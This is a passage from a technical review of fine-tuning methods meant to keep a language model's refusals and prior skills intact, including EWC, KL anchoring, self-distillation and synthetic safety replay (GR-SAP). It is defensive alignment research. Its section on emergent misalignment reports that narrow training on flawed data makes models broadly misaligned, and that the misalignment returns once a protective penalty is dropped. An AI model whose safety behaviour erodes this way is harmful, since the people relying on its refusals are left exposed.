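4. Penalise the alignment-critical part in proportion to F, and add a separate penalty to keep the remainder stable.
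5. Add two "collision" penalties, one for changing the same weights in both parts and one for the two parts pointing in similar directions.

Das and colleagues' main result comes from training a Llama 3 model to write summaries. The model refused 91.3% of unsafe prompts before this training, 71.4% after training with plain LoRA, and 92.3% after training with AlignGuard-LoRA. They report almost no loss on standard language tests.

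If the method works as described, its penalty needs only the new data, which would put the method at level two. But it is hard to see why it should work, because F here measures sensitivity to the new task. The penalty may therefore protect the weights that the new task needs and leave the weights behind refusals free to change, as in the third row of the two-weight table.

To answer this, Das and colleagues made artificial updates along each direction and counted refusals on DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 unsafe and 5,000 safe prompts. They report that updates along the most sensitive directions also did the most damage to refusals. Because this test uses harmful prompts, it moves the whole procedure to level three or higher. The main refusal rates also come from DriftCheck, so the same benchmark supported both the choice of directions and the final result.

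Some of the reported numbers are also hard to reconcile. The paper describes the change from 71.4% to 92.3% as a 50% reduction in drift, but it removes the whole loss and adds a point. The collision penalty on direction raises a more serious problem. If P is the projection onto the sensitive directions, the two parts of an update X are PX and (I − P)X, and their inner product is

trace(Xᵀ P (I − P) X) = 0

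because P(I − P) is zero for any such projection. The two parts are always perpendicular, so this penalty is always zero and removing it should change nothing. Yet the paper reports that removing it increased drift by 11.4%. Either the code differs from the description or the measurements are very noisy. The results need replication before anyone relies on them to keep a model safe.

### Memory for an 8-billion-weight model

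EWC stores the old weights and a Fisher value for each one, in addition to the new weights. Zheng and colleagues put the total at three times the size of the model. At two bytes per number, an 8-billion-weight model takes 16 GB, so the new weights, old weights and Fisher values take 48 GB. Storing the Fisher values at four bytes each raises this to 64 GB. Gradients and the optimizer's state require additional memory, as they do in any full fine-tuning.

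An adapter removes the need for a second copy of the old weights, since the frozen matrices are the old weights. The fine-tuner can then choose where to apply the penalty:

- **On the full update BA:** F still has 8 billion entries, so the frozen model and F take 32 GB at two bytes per number.
- **On the adapter's own values, as in LaLoRA:** rank-16 adapters on every matrix in the layers of Llama 3.1 8B contain about 42 million values. At four bytes each, F for these takes less than 0.2 GB.

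Penalizing changes to LoRA's A and B matrices separately uses fewer resources than penalizing changes to their product, but may protect less. In an image model that learned 100 classes in ten stages, Zheng and colleagues measured a final accuracy of 83.0% with plain LoRA, 86.4% with separate penalties, and 87.9% with a penalty on the product. Separate penalties ignore that the effect of a change to A depends on B.

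They also tried an F computed once in advance and never updated, which is what a fine-tuner without the old data would normally have. It reached only 83.9%, which they attribute to noise from the frozen weights. But they computed this F on the data for all ten stages, including those the model had yet to learn, so it may also have protected weights that the new stages needed to change. That would explain why this version was the worst at learning new classes.

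### Results on language models in 2026

Zheng and colleagues trained two language models on five text-classification tasks in a row, applying the EWC penalty to the full update. On T5-large, final accuracy averaged over three task orders was 76.4% with EWC and 75.0% with O-LoRA, which keeps the updates for different tasks perpendicular. On Llama 3.2 1B, it was 63.1% with EWC and 60.3% with the best alternative.

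*GAIN* (2026) trained GPT-2 Large on a series of text domains with different values of λ. With λ at 1,000, performance on earlier domains worsened by 3.3%. It improved by 5.3% at 10,000 and by 11.7% at 100,000, though the model then adapted less to each new domain. The paper's method did better than the strongest of these settings on both measures. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) also applied EWC to a language model. It rescaled each task's F to match the average size of the first task's, so that no task dominated merely because its gradients were larger.

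EWC can therefore work on language models, at least on these fairly small ones, but all three papers computed F from each task's data before moving on to the next task. The results don't show whether EWC works when the old data is missing, and they cover classification and text prediction, not refusals or honesty. Zheng and colleagues cite two earlier attempts to protect a large language model with a fixed F, one of which estimated it on a broad benchmark. They reject these as impractical for a long series of tasks, but that objection doesn't apply to a company that fine-tunes a model once.

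A fine-tuner with suitable prompts for estimating F could instead measure the KL divergence on those prompts directly, by running both the original model and the one being trained on them during training. EWC's penalty only approximates this divergence, and its quadratic formula underestimates large changes. The direct measurement needs extra computation throughout training, whereas EWC computes F once, before training starts.

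## Does holding the outputs close to the old model's preserve its behaviour?

KL anchoring adds the divergence between the old and new models to the training loss, instead of the quadratic estimate that EWC uses. At each position in an answer, both models assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and the penalty grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart:

L = L_new + λ × (average of Dₜ over the tokens t)

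Here L_new is the ordinary SFT loss per token and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dₜ can run in either direction:

- Old to new, which papers call forward KL: Dₜ = Σᵥ P_old(v) × ln(P_old(v) / P_new(v))
- New to old, or reverse KL: Dₜ = Σᵥ P_new(v) × ln(P_new(v) / P_old(v))

The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and both probabilities depend on the prompt and the part of the answer before position t.

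The reference model also has to process every training example. With a low-rank adapter, this doesn't require a second copy of the model. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, run each batch through the network a second time with the adapter switched off. Full fine-tuning does require a second complete model. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, fully fine-tuned a 32-billion-weight model that takes 64 GB per copy. They split the trained copy across eight GPUs but kept a whole frozen reference copy on each one, and memory use peaked at 101 GB per GPU.

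### Where the penalty comes from

Li and Hoiem developed the idea for image classifiers in *Learning without Forgetting* (2017). Suppose a network recognises animals, and someone who no longer has the animal photographs wants it to recognise furniture as well. They run the furniture pictures through the old network and save the animal scores it gives each one. The network then learns the furniture labels through a new set of outputs, while a second loss term keeps its animal scores on those pictures close to the saved ones. The method needs only the old weights and the new data, so it is at level two of the four levels of "data-free".

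A language model has only one set of outputs, so the SFT loss and the penalty both act on the probability of the next token, and they often push it in opposite directions.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a similar term. The model writes an answer y to a prompt x, a reward model trained on people's preferences gives it a score r, and training maximises

r(x, y) − β ln(P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x))

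The average of the logarithm over answers that the new model writes is the new-to-old divergence. Developers mostly use this term to stabilise training and to stop the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) note in *RL's Razor* that practitioners have also found it reduces forgetting.

The main weakness of KL anchoring in SFT is that fine-tuners usually compute the penalty on the new data. If a company trains a model on recipes, the penalty measures changes in how it writes recipes, but not whether it has started to answer questions about poisons. The penalty can protect refusals only indirectly, by making the shared weights move less than they otherwise would.

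### How well the divergence predicts forgetting

How far a fine-tuned model's outputs diverge from the old model's on the new task can be a good guide to how much it forgets elsewhere. Shenfeld and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen 2.5 3B, which they trained separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. The reinforcement learning used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. SFT used worked answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and from GPT-4o for chemistry.

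One study trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could reach between learning a new task and keeping older skills. With reinforcement learning, the models learned the new task while their average score on six tests of older skills barely changed. SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing older skills, most sharply in mathematics.

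To look for the cause, the researchers designed an experiment small enough to repeat hundreds of times. They first trained a small network to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. For the digits, any answer with the same parity counted as correct, so the network could label a picture of a 4 as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained it on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

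The old-to-new divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, and the results for SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The new-to-old divergence accounted for 93%. Changes in the weights accounted for only 58%, even when scaled by Fisher information from the old task's inputs. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

This problem has many correct answers, which allowed a further test. Suppose that for every picture of an even digit, the old network gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%. Training it to answer 0 for all these pictures would make it always right on them, with a new-to-old divergence of ln(1/0.18) ≈ 1.71 nats. Training it to give each even digit 20% would also make it always right, but with a divergence of only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats.

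For each picture, Shenfeld and colleagues computed the fully correct distribution closest to the old network's and drew SFT labels from it. A network trained on these labels forgot less than one trained with reinforcement learning. (The paper measures closeness from old to new, which would make every fully correct distribution infinitely far away, because the old network gives wrong digits some probability. Measuring from new to old avoids this.) SFT on answers written by a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The choice of training answers therefore mattered more than the algorithm.

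### A penalty that did not help

None of the SFT runs in *RL's Razor* included a KL penalty. Chavan and colleagues tested one as an alternative to Subspace Tuning. They trained Qwen3-8B on the financial questions of FinQA, with a new-to-old KL penalty on the tokens of the training answers. Before training, the model averaged 78.0 on five tests of prior capability.

| Penalty strength λ | Accuracy on FinQA | Prior capability |
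|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.4 | 23.6 |
| 0.001 | 73.4 | 23.2 |
| 0.01 | 71.3 | 21.3 |
| 0.1 | 66.0 | 10.6 |

The strongest penalty made the model worse at both the new task and the old ones. The model solved none of the coding problems. It solved 14.2% of the school maths problems, compared with 41.8% without a penalty and 94.4% before fine-tuning.

The results for science questions are harder to interpret because Chavan and colleagues did not train a model without a penalty for comparison. With the same three penalties, prior capability was between 60.1 and 64.3. Their main experiments did include a model trained without a penalty, but the averages are not comparable because the original model's score on one of the five tests was very different there. On three of the other tests, the original model scored about the same both times, and the model with the weakest penalty did much better than ordinary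 SFT had: 49.5 against 38.4 in graduate-level science, 60.4 against 36.6 in coding, and 55.1 against 46.2 in following instructions. A penalty of 0.001 changed almost nothing on FinQA, so some other difference between the runs is a more likely explanation than the penalty. Still, the science results don't show that the penalty failed.

Chen and colleagues had more success with a new-to-old penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on questions and worked solutions about analog circuits, and the penalty raised its score on a circuits test by 2.71 percentage points over plain SFT. The gain was larger for a 7-billion-weight model. They attribute the gains to reduced forgetting, but the test covers the new subject, so the gains are weak evidence that the penalty preserved prior behaviour.

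### Why penalising the divergence can fail

In *RL's Razor*, the models that stayed close to the original did so because their training answers were already close to what the original would have written. A penalty for moving away from the original model leaves the training answers unchanged, so the result is a compromise between fitting those answers and staying close to the original, and that compromise may be poor.

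The effect on a single token shows why. With an old-to-new penalty, the loss is lowest when

P_new = (target + λ P_old) / (1 + λ)

where the target gives the training token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Suppose the old model gave that token a probability of 1%. If the network could set this one distribution freely, it would end up giving the token these probabilities:

| λ | Old-to-new penalty | New-to-old penalty |
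|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 50.5% | 27.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 5.6% |

The model still copies the training token almost every time at a penalty strength of 0.1, the highest that Chavan and colleagues tried, but hardly learns it at 10. No strength in between lets it learn the token thoroughly and stay close to the old model. This trade-off doesn't explain why the strongest penalty damaged the older skills, which may have to do with the optimisation. Chance may also have played a part, since Chavan and colleagues give only one result for each setting.

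The two papers also apply the divergence to different text. For whole answers, the old-to-new divergence is

average over answers y written by the old model of Σₜ Dₜ

A penalty on the training data instead computes Dₜ along answers the model didn't write, which in the science experiment came from DeepSeek R1. After a few hundred tokens of R1's reasoning, Qwen is continuing a text it would probably never have produced. Keeping its probabilities close to the old model's there may do little to preserve its behaviour in the answers it writes itself.

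The choice of prompts is a problem when divergence from the old model is used as a penalty, though it was not when divergence was used for prediction. If the divergence is only measured, its size on the new task reflects how much training has disturbed the network as a whole. Once it is part of the loss, training can reduce it on the new task's prompts without reducing it on others.

The direction of the penalty probably matters less. Both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the digit experiment, although the table shows that the same λ can have quite different effects in each.

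The type of model may also matter. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on their circuits data lowered the circuits test score of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, from 80.78% to below 75%, while the ordinary chat model improved by more than 15 points. Qwen3-8B was also producing long reasoning when the penalty failed, so it may have been an unusually difficult case.

One way to reduce the conflict is to stop imitating the training text where the two models' predictions differ most. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) ranks the tokens in each batch by how far the new model's predictions diverge from the old model's, and separately by the model's uncertainty. For tokens at the top of either ranking, it drops the SFT loss and applies only the KL penalty and a term that keeps probability spread across several possible tokens. After training on 3,000 maths solutions, Qwen3-4B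 answered 41.7% of competition problems correctly on the first try, compared with 41.0% for ordinary SFT. With 32 tries per problem, the figures were 68.4% and 63.3%. These scores again measure only the new task. The method is also risky for teaching new facts, because the tokens that the old model predicts poorly may be the ones that contain those facts.

### Emergent misalignment returns

A penalty on the new data works better when that data is the problem. Kaczér and colleagues trained models on four datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, covering code, law, medicine and security, and asked them general questions. The KL penalty was effective at preventing broad misalignment and kept the answers coherent. This makes sense because the shift towards bad answers begins on the new data, where the penalty opposes it, so the penalty doesn't need to cover the unrelated questions where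 the damage would later appear.

The penalty also stopped the models from learning the flawed answers themselves. Kaczér and colleagues count that as a drawback because they wanted a defence that lets customers train a narrow behaviour, but it would help a fine-tuner who didn't know the data was bad. A more serious drawback for ordinary use is that the penalised models did poorly on a harmless arithmetic task that required behaviour unlike the original model's, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones.

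The protection from a KL penalty may also be temporary. Kaczér and colleagues report that in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026), the penalty suppressed broad misalignment, but a minimal amount of further training without it brought the misalignment back. Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one field, and is more stable. A model that a penalty has kept narrowly misaligned therefore tends to become broadly misaligned when training continues without the penalty.

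This is another reason to keep a penalty on until the last step instead of fading it out as RecAdam does. The result also suggests a risk for companies that let customers fine-tune their models further, because those customers may train without a penalty.

### Anchoring on harmful prompts

The four KL penalties above all use the new data, but they don't have to. As with EWC, a fine-tuner could use public harmful requests and the reference model's answers to them, adding these texts to each batch and applying only the KL penalty to them. This would directly penalise a loss of refusals, and the penalty wouldn't compete with the SFT loss on the same tokens, because the model has no new answers to learn for these prompts.

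Matching the old model's probabilities also differs from ordinary SFT on its refusals. If the old model refused a request 98% of the time, the penalty is lowest when the new model also refuses 98% of the time. SFT on a single saved refusal keeps pushing the rate towards 100%, which could encourage over-refusal. To limit over-refusal, the fine-tuner could also apply the penalty to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which would encourage the new model to answer them as often as the old one did. The fine-tuner could preserve honesty and character in the same way, by including prompts that test them.

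Averaging over tokens could make such a penalty very weak. The first few words largely determine whether an answer is a refusal. Once an answer has begun with "I can't help with that", both models will probably continue it similarly. In the earlier example, where the refusal rate fell from 98% to 60%, the old-to-new divergence was 0.42 nats. If all of that divergence came from the first token of a 200-token answer, the average would be 0.0021 nats per token. Giving more weight to the first few tokens, or summing over the answer, would avoid this dilution.

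### Choosing closer training answers

The oracle experiment suggests changing the training answers instead of the loss. Most fine-tuners can't compute the correct answers closest to the old model's outputs, but they can use the old model to help write them.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the model as its own teacher. Each training example has a question and an expert's answer, and a training step works as follows:

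1. The model reads only the question and writes an answer.
2. A second copy, the teacher, reads the question and the expert's answer, with an instruction to respond in its own way. It then computes its probabilities for each token of the answer from step 1.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The teacher's weights are a running average of the model's own. The method uses text sampled from the model being trained (on-policy data) and needs only the old weights and the new data. In theory, training should minimise the divergence from the model to the teacher, but the opposite direction worked best in practice.

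The approach depends on the teacher being both correct and close to the original model. On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct tool 42% of the time by itself and 100% of the time as the teacher, with the expert's answer in its prompt. The teacher diverged from the original model by 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after supervised fine-tuning on the expert answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that, of the methods they tried, only self-distillation taught the model tool use, chemistry or medicine without a significant loss of prior capability. They also taught the model new facts by training it on questions about natural disasters of 2025. It got 89% of direct questions fully right after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning. On questions that depended on those facts indirectly, it got 98% right after self-distillation and 80% after supervised fine-tuning.

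The method uses about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes roughly four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from an example in its prompt. On chemistry, a 3-billion-parameter model scored lower than it did with SFT, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models scored four and seven points higher. The trained models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text", which they learned from a teacher that had a text to refer to. Ignoring the first few tokens in the loss mostly removed these phrases. But if those tokens also determine whether the model refuses, ignoring them removes the teacher's influence where it may matter most for refusals.

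#### Mixing tokens from two versions of the prompt

*MIXSD* (2026) presents a simpler method for teaching facts. The old model writes each training answer one token at a time, with each token drawn at random from one of two prompts, only one of which includes the correct answer. Ordinary SFT then trains on the finished text. The table shows the results of teaching Qwen3-8B a set of invented facts.

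| Method | Recall of the new facts | Prior capability |
|---|---|---|
| (before fine-tuning) | 0 | 72.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 100 | 46.1 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 99 | 61.8 |
| MixSD, no tokens from the plain prompt | 100 | 66.7 |
| MixSD, 30% from the plain prompt | 99 | 70.0 |
| MixSD, 50% from the plain prompt | 97 | 72.4 |
| MixSD, 70% from the plain prompt | 73 | 70.8 |

Having the old model phrase the answers gives most of the improvement over SFT, even with no mixing. In ordinary SFT on facts, the old model assigned a probability below about 1 in 3,000 to between 27% and 42% of the training tokens. With 30% mixing, the share was 4% to 8%.

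The model learned the facts even though half the tokens came from a prompt without them, probably because wrong guesses vary, so the right answer is still the most common one. At 70%, a popular wrong guess can become more common than the right answer. The method might also make the model less honest, because some of the training answers may be confident guesses about things the old model didn't know. The paper does not test for that.

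The advantage shrank when the new material was a skill. After learning invented arithmetic rules with 30% mixing, Qwen3-8B applied them correctly 89.1% of the time, but its accuracy at working out simple rules from examples fell from 65.4% to 28.6%. After SFT, that accuracy was only 2.4%.

#### When self-distillation still forgets

On-policy self-distillation was less reliable in these experiments. Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, averaged 5.1 on the older tests after training on the invented facts with self-distillation, compared with 14.3 after ordinary SFT.

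Chavan and colleagues also found large losses when they applied the method of Shenfeld and colleagues to Qwen3-8B, whose prior capability was 81.0 before training:

| New data | New task, before | New task, SFT | New task, self-distillation | Prior capability, SFT | Prior capability, self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2 | 77.6 | 88.1 | 55.5 | 57.0 |
| Finance | 70.5 | 72.3 | 67.9 | 23.7 | 56.0 |
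| Pathology | 78.3 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 34.7 | 62.0 |
| Medicine | 74.8 | 72.9 | 79.6 | 36.3 | 66.3 |

Self-distillation preserved more prior capability than SFT every time, but the average score still fell by 24 points after training on science and by 15 to 25 points in the other cases. Much of the loss came from one test of whether the model follows precise formatting instructions. The score on that test fell from 85.6 to 25.3 after science training, which accounts for half of the drop in the average, and to 25.1 after medical training, which accounts for more than four-fifths. The medical model kept most of its knowledge and mathematical ability, but it would be unusable for a company whose software relies on the model's output format.

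Qwen3-8B reasons at length before it answers, which may explain part of the difference from the original results. It can't explain all of it, because Chavan and colleagues also got mixed results with Qwen2.5-7B, the model in the original paper, on the same three kinds of data. Self-distillation on tool use reduced prior capability by 5.0 points, less than half the loss from SFT, but on medicine (10.6 points) and science (6.7 points) the loss was larger than with SFT. The results for SFT also differ between the papers, since training Olmo 3 on medical answers lowered its accuracy in the original experiments and raised it in the later ones. Self-distillation is promising, but fine-tuners can't depend on it until someone resolves these differences.

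Keeping the outputs close to the old model's also works well with limits on weight changes. When Chavan and colleagues added Subspace Tuning to self-distillation and recomputed the protected directions every 10 steps, average accuracy on the four new subjects stayed at about 80%, while average prior capability rose from 60.3 to 78.9, two points below the original model. This combined learning and retention better than either method did alone, though the experiments did not include harmful requests.

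## Can the model write its own replacement for the missing data?

Self-distillation changes the answers in the new data, but the prompts still come from the new task. The old model can also write examples of other things it does, such as turning down a dangerous request or explaining a poem. Mixing these examples into the new data, which is called synthetic replay, trains the old behaviour directly.

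In 1995 Robins proposed an early version of this idea, called pseudo-rehearsal, in which the trainer feeds random inputs to the old network, records its outputs, and mixes these pairs into the new data. Random inputs look little like real ones, so in 2017 Shin and colleagues introduced generative replay, which trains a second network to imitate the old images and uses the old classifier to label the imitations. A language model can generate both the inputs and the outputs, because it can write a prompt and then answer it.

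Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, did this in three steps:

1. The base model reads two examples of an earlier task and writes a new one. The team used the base model because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to imitate examples in its prompt.
2. The latest version of the model answers the new prompt, and its answer replaces the base model's.
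3. A clustering algorithm sorts the results into 20 groups, and the fine-tuner keeps the examples nearest the centre of each group.

The team trained Llama 2 7B Chat on five tasks in a row and scored its answers by overlap with reference answers. The final average score was 32.3 without replay and 52.6 with synthetic replay. Replaying stored real examples gave between 50 and 51, and training on all five tasks at once gave 52.8.

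However, the 20 examples per task used in the first step came from the real data. Huang and colleagues point out that people could write such examples by hand. That is easy for a known task such as translation, but someone fine-tuning a chat model may not know what its original data covered.

### Getting prompts without examples

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. In *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model wrote a plausible user request, which the team then sent back to it for an answer. They collected 4 million request-answer pairs this way. More than half of the requests from the larger Llama 3 model asked for information, and others asked for creative writing, advice, plans or help with mathematics.

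Context-free generation prompts the model with even less, only the marker that starts a text. The results resemble pretraining data more than conversations. When Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tried it on a small Llama 3.2 chat model in *Forgetting in Language Models*, the first three texts were a report of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

A fine-tuner who wants examples of a particular behaviour can instead ask the model to write about a relevant topic, as GR-SAP does for safety. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) proposes starting the text with fragments that receive high attention scores inside the model, on the theory that these carry the most knowledge.

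Magpie and context-free generation require control over the model's exact input. Anyone with the weights has that control, but a hosted service usually adds the markers itself.

### How closely does the text match the original data?

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, checked this on OLMo 2, whose post-training data is public. They prompted the 13-billion-parameter model with the marker for a user's turn, generated a million texts, and looked for the closest match to each among the model's 939,000 SFT examples. A separate model scored each pair for similarity of meaning, and they counted a match as memorised if it scored above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1.

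Many texts passed that threshold. In one case, OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic question and its worked solution but changed the incorrect answer options. The two texts scored 0.986 for similarity of meaning and 0.699 for matching characters. Barbero and colleagues estimate that counting matching characters would miss at least nine-tenths of the memorised data.

The typical text matched the training data less closely. In a smaller sample, the average best score was 0.892 with the user marker and 0.857 with only the marker that starts a text. Both are below the threshold, and the small gap between them suggests that much of the score reflects a resemblance that almost any text from the model would have. The model also reproduced some training examples closely and others hardly at all. It did best on examples that had many near-duplicates or resembled its earlier training data.

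To test whether the extracted text could replace the original, the team trained the 7-billion-weight base model on about 930,000 examples of it. Most scores were close to those from training on the real data, and school maths rose from 73.8% to 78.5%. But accuracy at following precise instructions fell from 66.2% to 50.3%, probably because the extracted set contained too few examples of such instructions. Qwen3-8B lost the same skill in the self-distillation experiments. None of the eight tests measured refusals.

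### Does replay preserve general skills?

Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, show that training on the old model's own text amounts to KL anchoring. Over whole texts x, the divergence from the old model to the new one is

KL = average over texts x written by the old model of [ln P_old(x) − ln P_new(x)]

The first term doesn't depend on the new weights, so minimising the divergence means minimising the average of −ln P_new(x), which is the ordinary next-token loss on text from the old model. The fine-tuner generates this text once and doesn't need to keep the old model in memory during training.

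This was tested by teaching school maths to OLMo 1B, a base model. The second column shows the average score on four sets of tests of common sense, knowledge and reasoning.

| Method | Prior capability | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| (before fine-tuning) | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary SFT | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| SFT plus the model's own answers to the new prompts | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| SFT plus real pretraining data | 24.7 | 15.1 |
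| SFT plus context-free text | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| LoRA | 28.2 | 20.2 |
| L2 penalty | 27.3 | 28.4 |

Context-free text gave the best combination. Adding the model's own answers to the new prompts worked badly because each maths problem then had two conflicting answers, one of them usually wrong. A context-free set a tenth the size of the new data still kept prior capability at 27.6. The model scored close to chance on two of the four test sets even before training, so nearly all of the difference comes from the other two.

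Bansal and Sanghavi also trained a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on medical questions. Ordinary SFT raised its medical score from 41.6 to 48.1 but lowered its score on competition maths from 45.0 to 35.8. When they added context-free text to the training data, the model scored 52.5 on medicine and 51.7 on maths. Ordinary SFT also halved how often the model wrote "Wait", a sign that it is checking its work, and adding the context-free text restored most of this. The maths test, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so the apparent improvement over the original model may be due to chance.

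Marek and colleagues compared the next-token loss with a KL penalty on the same replay text. On text from the old model, the two have the same gradient on average, but the next-token loss is noisier because it counts only the sampled token as correct. When they taught the small Llama model a hardware description language, the KL penalty prevented almost all forgetting, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from Olmo 3's public pretraining data. Using the next-token loss on the public text caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn that text.

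#### Public text with a KL penalty

Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) had better results with public text in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They trained low-rank adapters for Qwen 2.5 chat models on five small writing tasks, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, with 1,000 examples each. For replay, they added one passage of web text per example and trained on it with the next-token loss. They also applied a new-to-old KL penalty to the new data. The table shows averages across four model sizes. "Loss" is the fall in scores on six tests of prior capability, and "gain" is the improvement on the new task.

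| KL weight | Loss, no replay | Gain, no replay | Loss, with replay | Gain, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Replay alone removed about two-thirds of the forgetting and barely reduced learning on the new task. Adding the weakest penalty cut forgetting to less than a fifth of what ordinary training caused, and the model learned the new task just as well. Stronger penalties removed the remaining forgetting but also reduced the improvement on the new task.

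The KL penalty on new data also worked far better here than it did when Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on financial questions. The answers in these tasks are short, and Qwen 2.5 doesn't reason at length before answering, so staying close to the old model may conflict less with learning the task.

The next-token loss on public text helped Riemer and colleagues but did harm in the Llama experiment, which is harder to explain. Marek and colleagues had about 200,000 examples of new data, so their model may have trained on much more unfamiliar text. The papers also disagree about text from the model itself. Riemer and colleagues tried it and found that it varied too little to make a meaningful difference, but they don't describe how they generated it.

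#### When replay isn't enough

Replay can't prevent forgetting when a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained a tiny model on English until it was close to the limit of what it could store, then taught it Spanish with a KL penalty on text it had generated. It could learn Spanish only by losing English. A model of the same size with much less pretraining learned Spanish without that loss. Companies that fine-tune small models may face this limit, because developers often train these models on far more text than is efficient to make use of their low running costs.

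Marek and colleagues also found that larger models forget less, whereas Riemer and colleagues found that forgetting without protection rose from 9.3 points in the smallest model to 20.9 in the largest. This increase may come from the training settings, which Riemer's team chose using one of the smaller models and then applied to all of them.

Some developers already combine synthetic and real replay. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that included conversations and reasoning written by the unmodified model. Because Nemotron's post-training data is public, the developers added some of that too.

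### GR-SAP

The experiments on general skills did not measure refusals. GR-SAP, the system that Fang and colleagues built, generates replay data specifically for safety. It works as follows:

1. **Write requests.** The fine-tuner tells the model that it refused a request that raised concerns about some topic, such as theft, and asks it to repeat the request. The fine-tuner also writes the opening words of the model's reply, so that it continues with the request itself. Fang and colleagues used 38 topics and drew 512 requests for each, or 19,456 in all.
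2. **Answer them.** The model receives each request as if it came from a user.
3. **Filter the requests.** A small language model measures how predictable each request is, and the system drops the most and least predictable 5%. It also drops near-duplicates and requests that have strayed from their topic.
4. **Revise unsafe answers.** An outside classifier, WildGuard, flags unsafe answers, typically less than 10% of the total. The model then sees the request again with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse, and the refusal replaces the original answer.
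5. **Mix.** The synthetic examples make up 10% of the training set. Half of them are revised answers, if there are enough.

Generating and processing the data takes about 13 minutes on one high-end GPU, and the fine-tuner can reuse it for other tasks.

In a training set of 10,000 examples, 1,000 are synthetic and 9,000 come from the new task. If r is the synthetic share, the training objective is equivalent to

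L = L_new + λ L_synthetic, where λ = r / (1 − r)

With r = 0.1, λ is 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11. Up to 500 of the 1,000 synthetic examples would be refusals that replaced unsafe answers.

#### Mismatched prompts and mismatched answers

Fang and colleagues split the divergence between the original safety data and the synthetic data into two parts:

KL(original ‖ synthetic) = KL(original prompts ‖ synthetic prompts) + average over original prompts of KL(original answers ‖ model's answers)

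Suppose that 90% of the original prompts were about violence and 10% about self-harm, but the model writes them in proportions of 99% and 1%. The mismatch in prompts is

0.9 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ 0.14 nats

If every answer in the original data was a refusal and the model refuses 98% of the time, the mismatch in answers is ln(1/0.98) ≈ 0.02 nats, which brings the total to about 0.16 nats. In this example, the choice of prompts matters much more than the quality of the answers.

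Fang and colleagues consider both parts of the divergence small in practice, but their evidence is limited. They compared the synthetic data with OLMo 2's real safety data using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The synthetic requests scored 0.455 and the answers 0.646, compared with averages of 0.293 and 0.244 for three public safety datasets. The synthetic data is therefore a better substitute than the public sets, but 0.455 is not a close match. They did not measure the second part of the divergence, and their argument that it is negligible assumes that the model's answers are left unchanged, which is no longer true after revision.

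#### Results

The table shows the average harmful-response rate over five harmless tasks, including maths and medical questions. BeaverTails and Aegis are public safety datasets. Fang and colleagues removed the answers labelled unsafe, then mixed in the rest at the same 10%.

| Model | Before | Ordinary SFT | With BeaverTails | With Aegis | With GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.60% | 0.95% | 14.01% | 2.53% | 0.50% |
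| Llama 3 | 3.73% | 6.28% | 31.60% | 3.62% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12.39% | 16.41% | 42.21% | 11.78% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 37.25% | 45.54% | 43.42% | 12.81% | 13.68% |

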